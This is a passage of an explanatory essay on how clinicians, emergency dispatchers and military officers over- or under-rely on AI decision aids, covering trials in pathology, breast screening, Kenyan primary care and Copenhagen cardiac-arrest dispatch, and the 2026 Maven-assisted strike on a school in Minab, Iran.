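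In 38 of the 560 answers, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI's advice and moved their estimate to the wrong side of the threshold, while in 29 an expert who had been wrong followed it to the right side. By this count, the advice did slightly more harm than good. Yet it also reduced the typical error in the experts' estimates, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. Both results can be true because a small change in an estimate can cross the threshold, while a large improvement that doesn't cross it leaves the decision unchanged.

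There were 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without it, but the countdown seemed to make them worse. The experts' wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 otherwise. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, and experts relied on it more when they felt confident in their AI-assisted answers.

This experiment used a working AI model that made real errors rather than planted ones. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because many of those images came from collections unlike the one it was trained on.

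The 7% figure could understate or overstate how often wrong advice turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. It is a share of all the answers, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. But people who judge the same image twice, weeks apart, sometimes give different answers without any help. None of the experts repeated the task unaided, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

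Other studies have found similar rates. Rosbach and colleagues cite an older review that put negative consultations at 6% to 11% across several medical specialties. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, a 2026 study, doctors classified deposits in the arteries of the neck from written reports. With help from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, junior doctors went from right to wrong in 33 of 800 readings, or 4.1%. Their most common error also fell from 88 cases to 21, a drop about twice as large as the total number of readings that went from right to wrong.

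The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with much more alarming results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

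Much of the contrast with pathology comes from differences in what the researchers counted. Dratsch and colleagues reported accuracy only for mammograms where the AI's suggestion was wrong, which made up 30% of the last 40. Spread over all 40, the drop is about 11 answers in 100 for the very experienced readers, not far from the pathologists' 7%, and 18 for the inexperienced. A hospital would need to know how often its own software is wrong before it could use either figure to estimate how many mistakes to expect.

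### Good advice that doctors leave unused

Doctors can also do badly by using AI too little. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half had a language model in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

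These doctors had access to an aid that outperformed them on these vignettes, but it hardly helped them. Some may have distrusted the aid and rejected good answers, while others may not have known how to get good answers from it. The scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

Physicians accepted much more help in a second trial, reported in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025). Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient over 65 who had felt oddly tired and short of breath after a walk but thought it was nothing serious. The physicians answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment, received GPT-4's advice after each, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80%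 among those who saw a Black woman.

Most of the room for improvement was in the first question. Only 12% of the physicians initially gave the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% wanted to arrange a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week. For this question and the next, the researchers showed the physicians a prepared answer from GPT-4, so they didn't have to think to ask for one. That may partly explain why they benefited more than the physicians in the 2024 trial, though the tasks also differed.

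This experiment used a single vignette, and no group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the gain could have come from a second look. It also shows little about whether the physicians could tell good advice from bad, because the prepared advice was sound. But when the researchers repeated the prompts on the version of ChatGPT available in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, which was the most common mistake.

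### What happens to real patients

Trials in screening programmes and clinics can measure whether patients do better when their clinicians have an AI, but they usually show less about how the clinicians used it.

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary or AI-supported breast screening in 2021 and 2022. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers they detected by 29%.

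Detecting more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, since some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. Doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers in women screened with AI (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 in women screened without it (1.76 per 1,000), a rate ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

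The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and they succeeded, because the whole interval lies below 1.20. They did not show that it was better, since a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. Lund University went further in its headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases".

Screening with AI caught a larger share of the cancers that were diagnosed, 80.5% compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, and gave no more false alarms. Those percentages imply that it found roughly 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the other 65 or so might have appeared at a later screening, and finding them early could save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish these possibilities or to show an effect on deaths.

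The trial is strong evidence that this arrangement of software and radiologists can save work without missing noticeably more cancers, but weaker evidence about the radiologists' judgement. When the software gave a cancer a low score, it removed the second reader before anyone had looked at the image, so it influenced the outcome partly by determining how much human attention the mammogram got. The main results also don't show how often radiologists dismissed the software's correct marks or accepted its wrong ones.

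In a comparable test of language models in Kenya, Penda Health and OpenAI studied AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during the visit and points out possible mistakes. Penda runs primary care clinics where clinical officers see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports that in the 2025 study, which covered nearly 40,000 visits, diagnostic errors fell by 16% and treatment errors by 13%.

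A randomised trial published in 2026 did not find that fewer errors led to healthier patients. Researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, and followed more than 9,600 patients. ReachMD reports that treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the AI and 2.0% without it. The officers with the AI wrote better records and planned treatment better, and ReachMD also reports lower antibiotic-related costs.

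The tool could still be useful. With about 100 treatment failures in each group, a rough calculation suggests that the trial could not rule out a fall of almost a fifth in failures, or a rise of more than a third. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* warns that the findings may not apply to richer countries, where care is already better.

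The trial counted failures within 14 days, and some benefits would take longer to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says AI Consult helped her recognise a possible heart defect that she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed it. An infant sent home with that defect might have seemed well two weeks later.

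Her account is one clinician's memory of a success. A clinician who followed bad advice from the tool might never learn it was wrong, so reporters are much less likely to hear about those cases. To compare successes with failures, a clinic would have to record the clinician's judgment before seeing the advice, the tool's recommendation, what the clinician then did, and the patient's condition months later. The vignette studies cover parts of the first three and the patient trials cover the last, but none of these experiments records all four for the same decision.

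## What happens when AI advises in emergencies?

Emergency dispatch centres tape every call, so they can keep unusually complete records of what a machine advised and what a person did. Researchers in Copenhagen used such records to test software that listens for signs of cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Every minute of delay lowers the odds of survival by about 10%, according to Safer Care Victoria's *Artificial intelligence in cardiac arrest*. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions while the ambulance is on its way.

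*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of software that alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. Between September 2018 and December 2019, the software processed 169,049 calls, updating its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second. It flagged 5,847 calls, and the researchers randomised 5,242 of them. In about half, the dispatcher's main screen showed the alert "Suspect cardiac arrest" (wording from trials.co, *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*). In the other half, the computer logged the alert but didn't show it. The dispatchers, all nurses or paramedics, were free to ignore an alert. If they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

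The researchers later checked a national registry to see which patients had really had a cardiac arrest. They excluded the false alarms and some other calls, such as those in which someone had started resuscitation before phoning, and analysed the remaining 654 calls.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
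| Average time from start of call to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest about 20 seconds after the software did, whether or not they could see the alert, so the alert had little effective authority over them.

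The trial can't rule out a modest benefit. By a rough calculation, the alerts could have done anything from lowering recognition by 2 percentage points to raising it by 7. The researchers sized the trial to detect a 10-point gain, the gap between the software and dispatchers in an earlier study. But they analysed only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points.

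### Why dispatchers passed over correct alerts

In 22 calls, dispatchers didn't recognise a cardiac arrest even though their screens showed a correct alert, a clear case of under-reliance. They missed another 32 arrests for which the computer had hidden the alert. If they had seen and obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests.

Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers detected 77.5%. But the software also raised many more false alarms. When dispatchers suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the software. Of the 2,581 alerts shown to dispatchers, 2,122 were false.

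That is a high proportion, but it works out at only about five visible alerts a day for the whole centre, which received more than 450 calls a day. If alarm fatigue played a part, it probably came from the share of alerts that were wrong rather than the number of alerts.

Dispatchers had even more reason to doubt an alert that contradicted their own judgement. Blomberg and colleagues counted 1,519 false alerts, shown or hidden, in calls where the dispatcher had sent less than the full response for a cardiac arrest. Comparing these with the 54 missed arrests suggests that when the software suspected an arrest and the dispatcher didn't, the software was right only about once in 29 times. (This is approximate, because a dispatcher can send the full response without recognising an arrest.)

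A dispatcher who rejected every alert she disagreed with would be right about 97% of the time. But missing an arrest is much worse than sending an unnecessary full response. Obeying every alert would have meant 1,519 extra full responses, about three a day, and increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. That is 28 extra responses for each additional arrest recognised. If recognising an arrest during the call saved one patient in ten, the city would send about 280 extra responses for each life saved, which seems worthwhile unless they delay help for other patients.

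This complicates the ideal of calibrated reliance. The dispatchers, like the nurse whose ward alarms were mostly false, may have judged the alerts' reliability quite accurately and still relied on them too little.

The researchers attributed the result to dispatchers not complying with the alerts. They concluded that high sensitivity isn't enough if dispatchers lack confidence in the software, and that they should have given dispatchers more training. They also wanted the software to raise fewer false alarms.

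*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that dispatchers had no easy way to tell a good alert from a bad one, since the software gave no reasons for its predictions. They could question the caller, but callers are often wrong about the most important symptom, the patient's breathing. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, reviewed 62 studies and found that the most frequently reported obstacle to recognising an arrest was agonal breathing, the gasping or snoring that occurs in 30% to 60% of arrests. Callers and dispatchers often mistake it for normal breathing. A dispatcher who hears "yes, he's breathing" therefore has seemingly good evidence against the alert. Patients who gasp are also more likely to survive, so these may be some of the worst alerts to ignore.

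The trial could not show whether dispatchers would come to depend on the software. The software was not working for about a quarter of the centre's calls and hid half of its alerts, so dispatchers could not take a blank screen to mean that there was no cardiac arrest. In permanent use, they might start to do so. The software missed about 165 of the 1,110 cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, and dispatchers could then make omission errors on some of those calls.

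### Later tools for emergency calls

The Australian state of Victoria developed a similar tool. The state government announced A$1.36 million for the project and predicted that it would save 185 more lives a year. Australia's Heart Foundation describes a randomised trial of the tool, led by Karen Smith, in a service whose call-takers had historically missed more than 20% of cardiac arrests.

Monash University's *No time to waste* describes the Australian alert as telling the operator to dispatch a high-priority ambulance and guide people at the scene through resuscitation. The project could have tested whether dispatchers respond better to an instruction than to an alert that only reports a suspicion. In August 2021, Safer Care Victoria reported early results in which the software made quick identification more likely, and said it expected final outcomes in March 2022. It now lists the project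 as completed but gives no final outcomes. When Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2024, the Copenhagen trial was still the only randomised trial of any method for improving recognition.

Emergency services have started using AI without waiting for more trials. Constantin (2026), in *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*, reported that the city's fire department had used software from Corti, a Copenhagen company, on all emergency medical calls since December 2023. The department had not told the public or reviewed the software under the city's surveillance ordinance. It was also routing callers to a nurse line in Texas.

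Routing creates a different danger from the one in Copenhagen. A dispatcher who follows wrong advice to send a caller to a nurse line may withhold an ambulance, whereas one who ignores a cardiac arrest alert still follows the ordinary procedure. According to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), a 2019 memo warned that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and the department began using the technology without addressing the warning. Experts have called on Seattle to suspend the software until a public evaluation is complete.

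Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals that 42% of US 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure doesn't show how many centres let AI influence urgent decisions. Respondents wanted to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Some short-staffed centres already use AI to handle non-emergency calls, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026). Handling these calls is routine only if they really are non-emergencies, and if software does the sorting, it may determine whether a caller reaches a human dispatcher at all.

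Results from hospital triage are more encouraging. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses with an AI triage tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. Emergency staff can therefore benefit from a decision aid, and one that nurses consult as they assign a priority may fit their work better than an alert during a phone call.

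### Doctors who stopped opening the tool

Dispatchers in Copenhagen could see the alerts, but in a 2026 emergency department study published in *Nature Medicine*, doctors opened the software less and less often. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes the four-week study, which followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units. Doctors in one unit had SHAKED, a decision aid built on several large language models.

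Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. If that rate held, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight.

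Yesil blames fatigue for the decline within shifts. That is plausible, but doctors late in a shift may also have more patients to look after, or may be finishing cases they have already discussed with the tool. Fatigue within a shift doesn't explain the fall over four weeks, unless the doctors were getting steadily more tired. They may instead have lost interest in a new tool or decided that it wasn't worth the time.

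They might have been right. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and the 9.4-minute reduction in consultation times could have been due to chance. Even an appropriate recommendation may not help a doctor who would have done the same thing anyway. So the falling use doesn't establish that doctors relied on the software too little, though it does show that good software can't influence decisions in cases where nobody opens it.

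The developers of what appears to be the same system, at Rambam hospital in Haifa, make much stronger claims. In Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026), they say it has cut admission times by an hour and waits for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. The piece also describes a young woman whose facial paralysis looked like a stroke. The system alerted doctors that she had recently had complex dental surgery, and a specialist found an infection.

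The developers chose this successful case, so it doesn't show how often the system helps. But doctors might be more likely to act on that alert because it reached them without their having to open anything and gave them a fact they could check. The Copenhagen alert also appeared automatically, but it gave its users no such fact.

### Following a robot that had got lost

People can also rely too much on machines in an emergency. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead volunteers to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled around. While each volunteer was in the meeting room, the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The volunteer came out to find the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked door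 they had entered through.

All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including those who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. This doesn't prove that they made a mistake, because a building can have a good back exit that a visitor hasn't seen. The volunteers' behavior in a small follow-up experiment is harder to defend. The robot pointed to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the doorway and no visible way out. Two of the six volunteers went in, two stayed beside the robot until the experimenters fetched them, and only two left the way they had come.

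Volunteers may have assumed that the experimenters had put the robot there for a good reason, and some may have suspected that the fire wasn't real. People in a real fire might behave differently, particularly in a building they know. Still, it is striking that volunteers followed the robot after it had visibly failed, because people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

### Why some people ignored the machine and others followed it

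No experiment has compared the dispatchers with the evacuees directly. The two groups differed in training, surroundings and much else, so any explanation of why one followed the machine and the other didn't is partly guesswork.

Both cases involved time pressure, so it can't explain the difference by itself. It probably pushes people towards whichever option takes the least effort. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the AI's estimate was already on the pathologists' screens, and they relied on it more under a ten-second countdown. An evacuee could follow the robot without working out a route. But a doctor in the emergency department saved time by leaving the software closed, and a dispatcher already questioning a caller could carry on. Hurrying can also weaken human judgement, which makes good advice more valuable. One study in the review by Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found that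 dispatchers who showed signs of stress left out essential questions.

The machines also gave different kinds of advice. The evacuees already believed there was an emergency because of the alarm and smoke, and they only needed to know where to go. In Copenhagen, a trained professional had to decide whether to believe the software's alert about an emergency she hadn't noticed. She had good reason to doubt it, because most of the earlier alerts she had seen were false. The evacuees had seen the robot fail at most once, and had never seen it give a false warning of fire.

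Accountability may also matter, though the evidence for it is weaker. A dispatcher is professionally responsible for the call, which could make her trust her own questioning over an unexplained alert, or make her afraid to ignore a warning the computer has recorded. The volunteers were responsible only for themselves, in a building where somebody else was in charge. None of these experiments varied who would answer for a mistake, and when Mosier and colleagues held pilots accountable, it had no significant effect.

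The robot pointed to a particular exit, whereas the Copenhagen alert indicated a suspicion and left the dispatcher to decide whether to act. Her instructions covered what to do if she accepted the alert, but not when to accept it. The service could have required her to send the full response after every alert, much as airlines require pilots to obey certain collision warnings at once. That would have reduced under-reliance but added about three extra responses a day.

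An alert could also prompt the dispatcher to do something less demanding, such as ask one more question about whether the patient is breathing normally. If each minute of delay lowers the odds of survival by 10%, a ten-second question lowers them by less than 2%. Asking it after every alert would take the whole centre only a few minutes a day. The question would have to distinguish gasping from normal breathing, or the dispatcher would get the same misleading answer again.

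## Who decides on a military strike when software proposes the targets?

An officer approving an air strike usually has nobody at the target to question, as a dispatcher can question a caller when in doubt about an alert. The officer relies on images and records that other people collected, sometimes years earlier. Software now searches those records, suggests targets and ranks them.

The United States does much of its software-aided targeting with the Maven Smart System, which is run by the data company Palantir and grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran. CSIS calls that a tenfold increase over what was possible before. The war began on 28 February 2026, and a primary school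 was among the buildings hit that morning.

### From sensor to strike

Computer-vision models in Maven mark possible military objects in satellite images with a yellow box, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Analysts therefore concentrate on what the software has flagged, and may never look at an object without a box.

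Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven's models have probably improved since.

If analysts decide that the warehouse is a military store, they add it to a database. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a March 2026 Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) database of thousands of potential enemy locations. Each location has a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. The warehouse may stay in the database for years, and people who consult its entry later may not see the evidence behind it.

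When a war approaches, planners draw up a list of targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. This resembles the triage screen that showed the doctor ten of her thirty patients. The man in bay 5 suffered because he ranked too low to appear, but here a high rank endangers the people in a wrongly labelled building.

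Legal advisers review the proposed targets. An optional step called target vetting checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Maven ranks the possible aircraft, ships or units for the strike by distance, fuel and time needed. A three-star general or admiral usually gives approval, or someone higher does if the target is sensitive.

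By the time a commander decides on a strike, software has influenced which images people examined, which sites reached the list and which weapons looked most suitable. The commander is free to refuse, but has little reason to if the database labels the site a "military store". If the label were "school", the commander would probably never see the site. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites military experts who said that identifying a site as a school would have taken it off the list. The database entry can therefore have more effective authority than the commander, if authority is judged by what would change the outcome.

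### Older systems that people trusted

This problem predates the use of machine learning to propose targets. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. Its software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned in training to trust the software.

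*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives an earlier example. In 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes labelled an Iranian passenger plane a fighter, and the crew shot it down, killing 290 people. Crootof blames automation bias, because other data contradicted the label. Navy investigators put more weight on stress and on crew members misreading accurate data.

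These crews had a reason to hurry because they believed they were about to come under attack. Strikes on fixed sites such as warehouses are usually less urgent, since the target will still be there the next day. If officers approve those strikes within seconds, it is more likely because they have so many to approve.

### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the army used Lavender in Gaza to generate tens of thousands of human targets, whom it marked as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said an automated tracking system then helped the army kill targets in their homes.

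According to a passage quoted in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without requiring them to check why it had selected someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source called the staff a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that it was a man. The army reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

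If this is accurate, the check could hardly catch the errors that mattered. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them, 95 of whom are men. A reviewer who only confirms that each target is a man will remove 5 of the 100 errors and approve the other 95. Even if he checks every name conscientiously, he may catch few more errors than Brandt, who rejected recommendations at random. On a list of 20,000 names, a 10% error rate would mean 2,000 people wrongly marked.

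The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom the army may attack. According to a longer IDF statement (2024, updated October 2026), the rules require an analyst to examine each case independently and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the identification before an operational commander decides whether to strike.

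Much of this is compatible with what the officers said. They described people approving a machine's output, and a rule requiring independent examination doesn't show how long the examinations took. But the two sides contradict each other about whether Lavender marked individuals as militants or only organised information about them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. The 20-second figure also comes from one anonymous person describing their own habit, so it may not be typical.

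### How long would it take to check 1,000 targets?

At 20 seconds each, one person could review 1,000 targets in under 6 hours. At 30 minutes each, the review would take 500 hours, or one day's work for 42 people on 12-hour shifts.

The US military could presumably find enough people to verify targets for 1,000 strikes a day if its commanders wanted to, although an opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft argues that humans cannot verify that many. At 30 minutes per target, the work would take about 42 reviewers on 12-hour shifts, and CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users. The 30 minutes is only an illustration, and some targets would need far longer. But even at eight hours per target, 1,000 people could do the work in one day.

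Adding more commanders is harder. If one officer had to approve all 1,000 targets in 24 hours, he would have about 86 seconds for each, even if he didn't sleep. He would have to rely on other people's checks, whether or not he used AI.

Reviewers can also check fixed targets long before the day of a strike. According to Albergotti, the United States has compiled lists of such targets over decades, military lawyers scrutinise them, and reviewers normally check them again 24 to 48 hours before an attack. Reviewing 1,000 sites over two years means only about ten a week, so a large number of strikes on the first day of a war doesn't prove that anyone rushed the reviews.

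The pressure may grow once forces have used up their prepared targets. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. Klare reports that Maven can go through damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. If forces strike those targets the same day, people have hours at most to review them, rather than years.

Reviewing a target early also has a drawback, because a building's use can change. If an analyst spent half an hour in 2014 confirming that a building belonged to a naval base, that conclusion might be badly wrong by 2026, even if it was correct at the time.

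### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, occupied a building that was once part of a naval base. Satellite images that the Post examined show a wall separating it from the base since 2015 and new entrances by early 2016. By 2017 it had an outdoor play area. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings, according to a Reuters report that Albergotti cites.

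A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual data entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one updated its entry.

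The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used for targeting were seven years old. If so, their age doesn't fully explain the mistake, because images from 2019 should have shown the wall, the separate entrances and the play area. Reviewers may not have looked for signs of a school because the entry already listed the site as military.

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the school's staff heard that the war had started and began calling parents to collect their children. At least two missiles hit the school soon afterwards, according to Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion, a teacher and the principal moved some pupils to the prayer room. The second missile hit that area, and only a few of the people sheltering there survived.

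Sources disagree about how many people died:

- Iranian state media gave a toll of at least 175, according to the Post. In July CNN cited a figure of 168 children and 14 adults, also from Iranian state media.
- The prosecutor of Minab County reduced the official toll from 168 to 156 in April. He counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child.
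- Airwars had identified at least 157 victims by name by October, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

The Airwars count is probably the most reliable, because its researchers matched individual names across many sources.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

The commanders had not seen the analyst's note, but they may have had other reasons for doubt. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, Cohen describes warnings in important databases that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

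If that is right, part of the failure was under-reliance. The databases carried a correct warning that the information was old, and the people in charge disregarded it. They had a better alternative than the Copenhagen dispatchers, who could lose a patient by spending too long on an alert. A commander could have left the doubtful sites off the first day's list until someone checked them.

Fewer people were available to do the checking. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation of the strike. According to that summary, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff working to prevent civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20. This fits Crootof's figure of about 166 people hired under the previous administration. The team at US Central Command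 (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Ten people working ten-hour days could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in five days, while one person would need 50 days. A larger team might still have missed the school, but its members would have been looking for civilians, and the evidence was visible in public satellite images.

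### What Maven did, and who blamed it

The Post reported that Maven suggested targets during the planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Nobody has publicly established whether Maven first proposed the Minab site or took it from an older list. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site wasn't already on a list. One person familiar with the strike said the site's entry described the building as a factory. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but couldn't say whether the missiles had simply hit the wrong building.

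The role of Claude, an Anthropic language model that was part of Maven at the time, is even less clear. The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports while people ran the targeting. CBS could not verify whether anyone had used Claude in the Minab strike. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, it had played.

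Explanations of the strike have changed over time, or at least their emphasis has.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the account | What they blamed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Officials speaking to the New York Times, as Klare reports | "Human error in wartime", and probably not new technology |
| 18 March | Former military officials and others speaking to Albergotti | Analysts who missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school |
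| July | Sources speaking to CNN, as Cohen reports | Outdated intelligence, and commanders who bypassed warnings about it |
| September | Officials describing an unpublished Pentagon review to Bloomberg, as Erfan reports | Flawed intelligence, old images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI |
| September | Palantir, replying to Bloomberg | Not its software: the company said there was no evidence of fault, and that it isn't responsible for the underlying data |

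Most of these accounts come from unnamed people, and Palantir has an obvious interest in the answer. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blames AI, but the summary below it lists AI as one of several causes. Not everyone ruled out AI in the spring. Klare also describes a preliminary CENTCOM assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

The March and September accounts conflict less than they seem to. According to Erfan, building and vetting target lists took minutes with Maven instead of hours, and some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it didn't. It is unclear from Erfan's summary whether they took the lack of a warning as reassurance. If they did, that was an omission error, which is both a human error and over-reliance on AI. Palantir could still be right that its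 software worked as designed, if nobody had designed it to catch old entries.

It is harder to say whether the school would have survived without Maven. The wrong entry came from people, probably years before the war. US forces have also made similar mistakes without this kind of software. In 2015 they hit a medical facility in Afghanistan and killed at least 42 people. But if CSIS is right about the tenfold increase, the military could have struck only about 100 targets that day without Maven. A small building beside a naval base might not have been one of them, or staff assembling its file by hand might have looked at a newer picture.

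So Maven may have made the strike more likely by speeding up the campaign, even if it had nothing to do with the original error. Correcting the database entry is the only change that would almost certainly have saved the school.

### The unpublished findings and the new checks

An investigator from outside CENTCOM submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress. The Associated Press reported in July that the Pentagon had released no findings after more than 120 days, although it had evidence of a strike on the school site almost immediately (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The CENTCOM commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had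 still not published its findings by 26 November.

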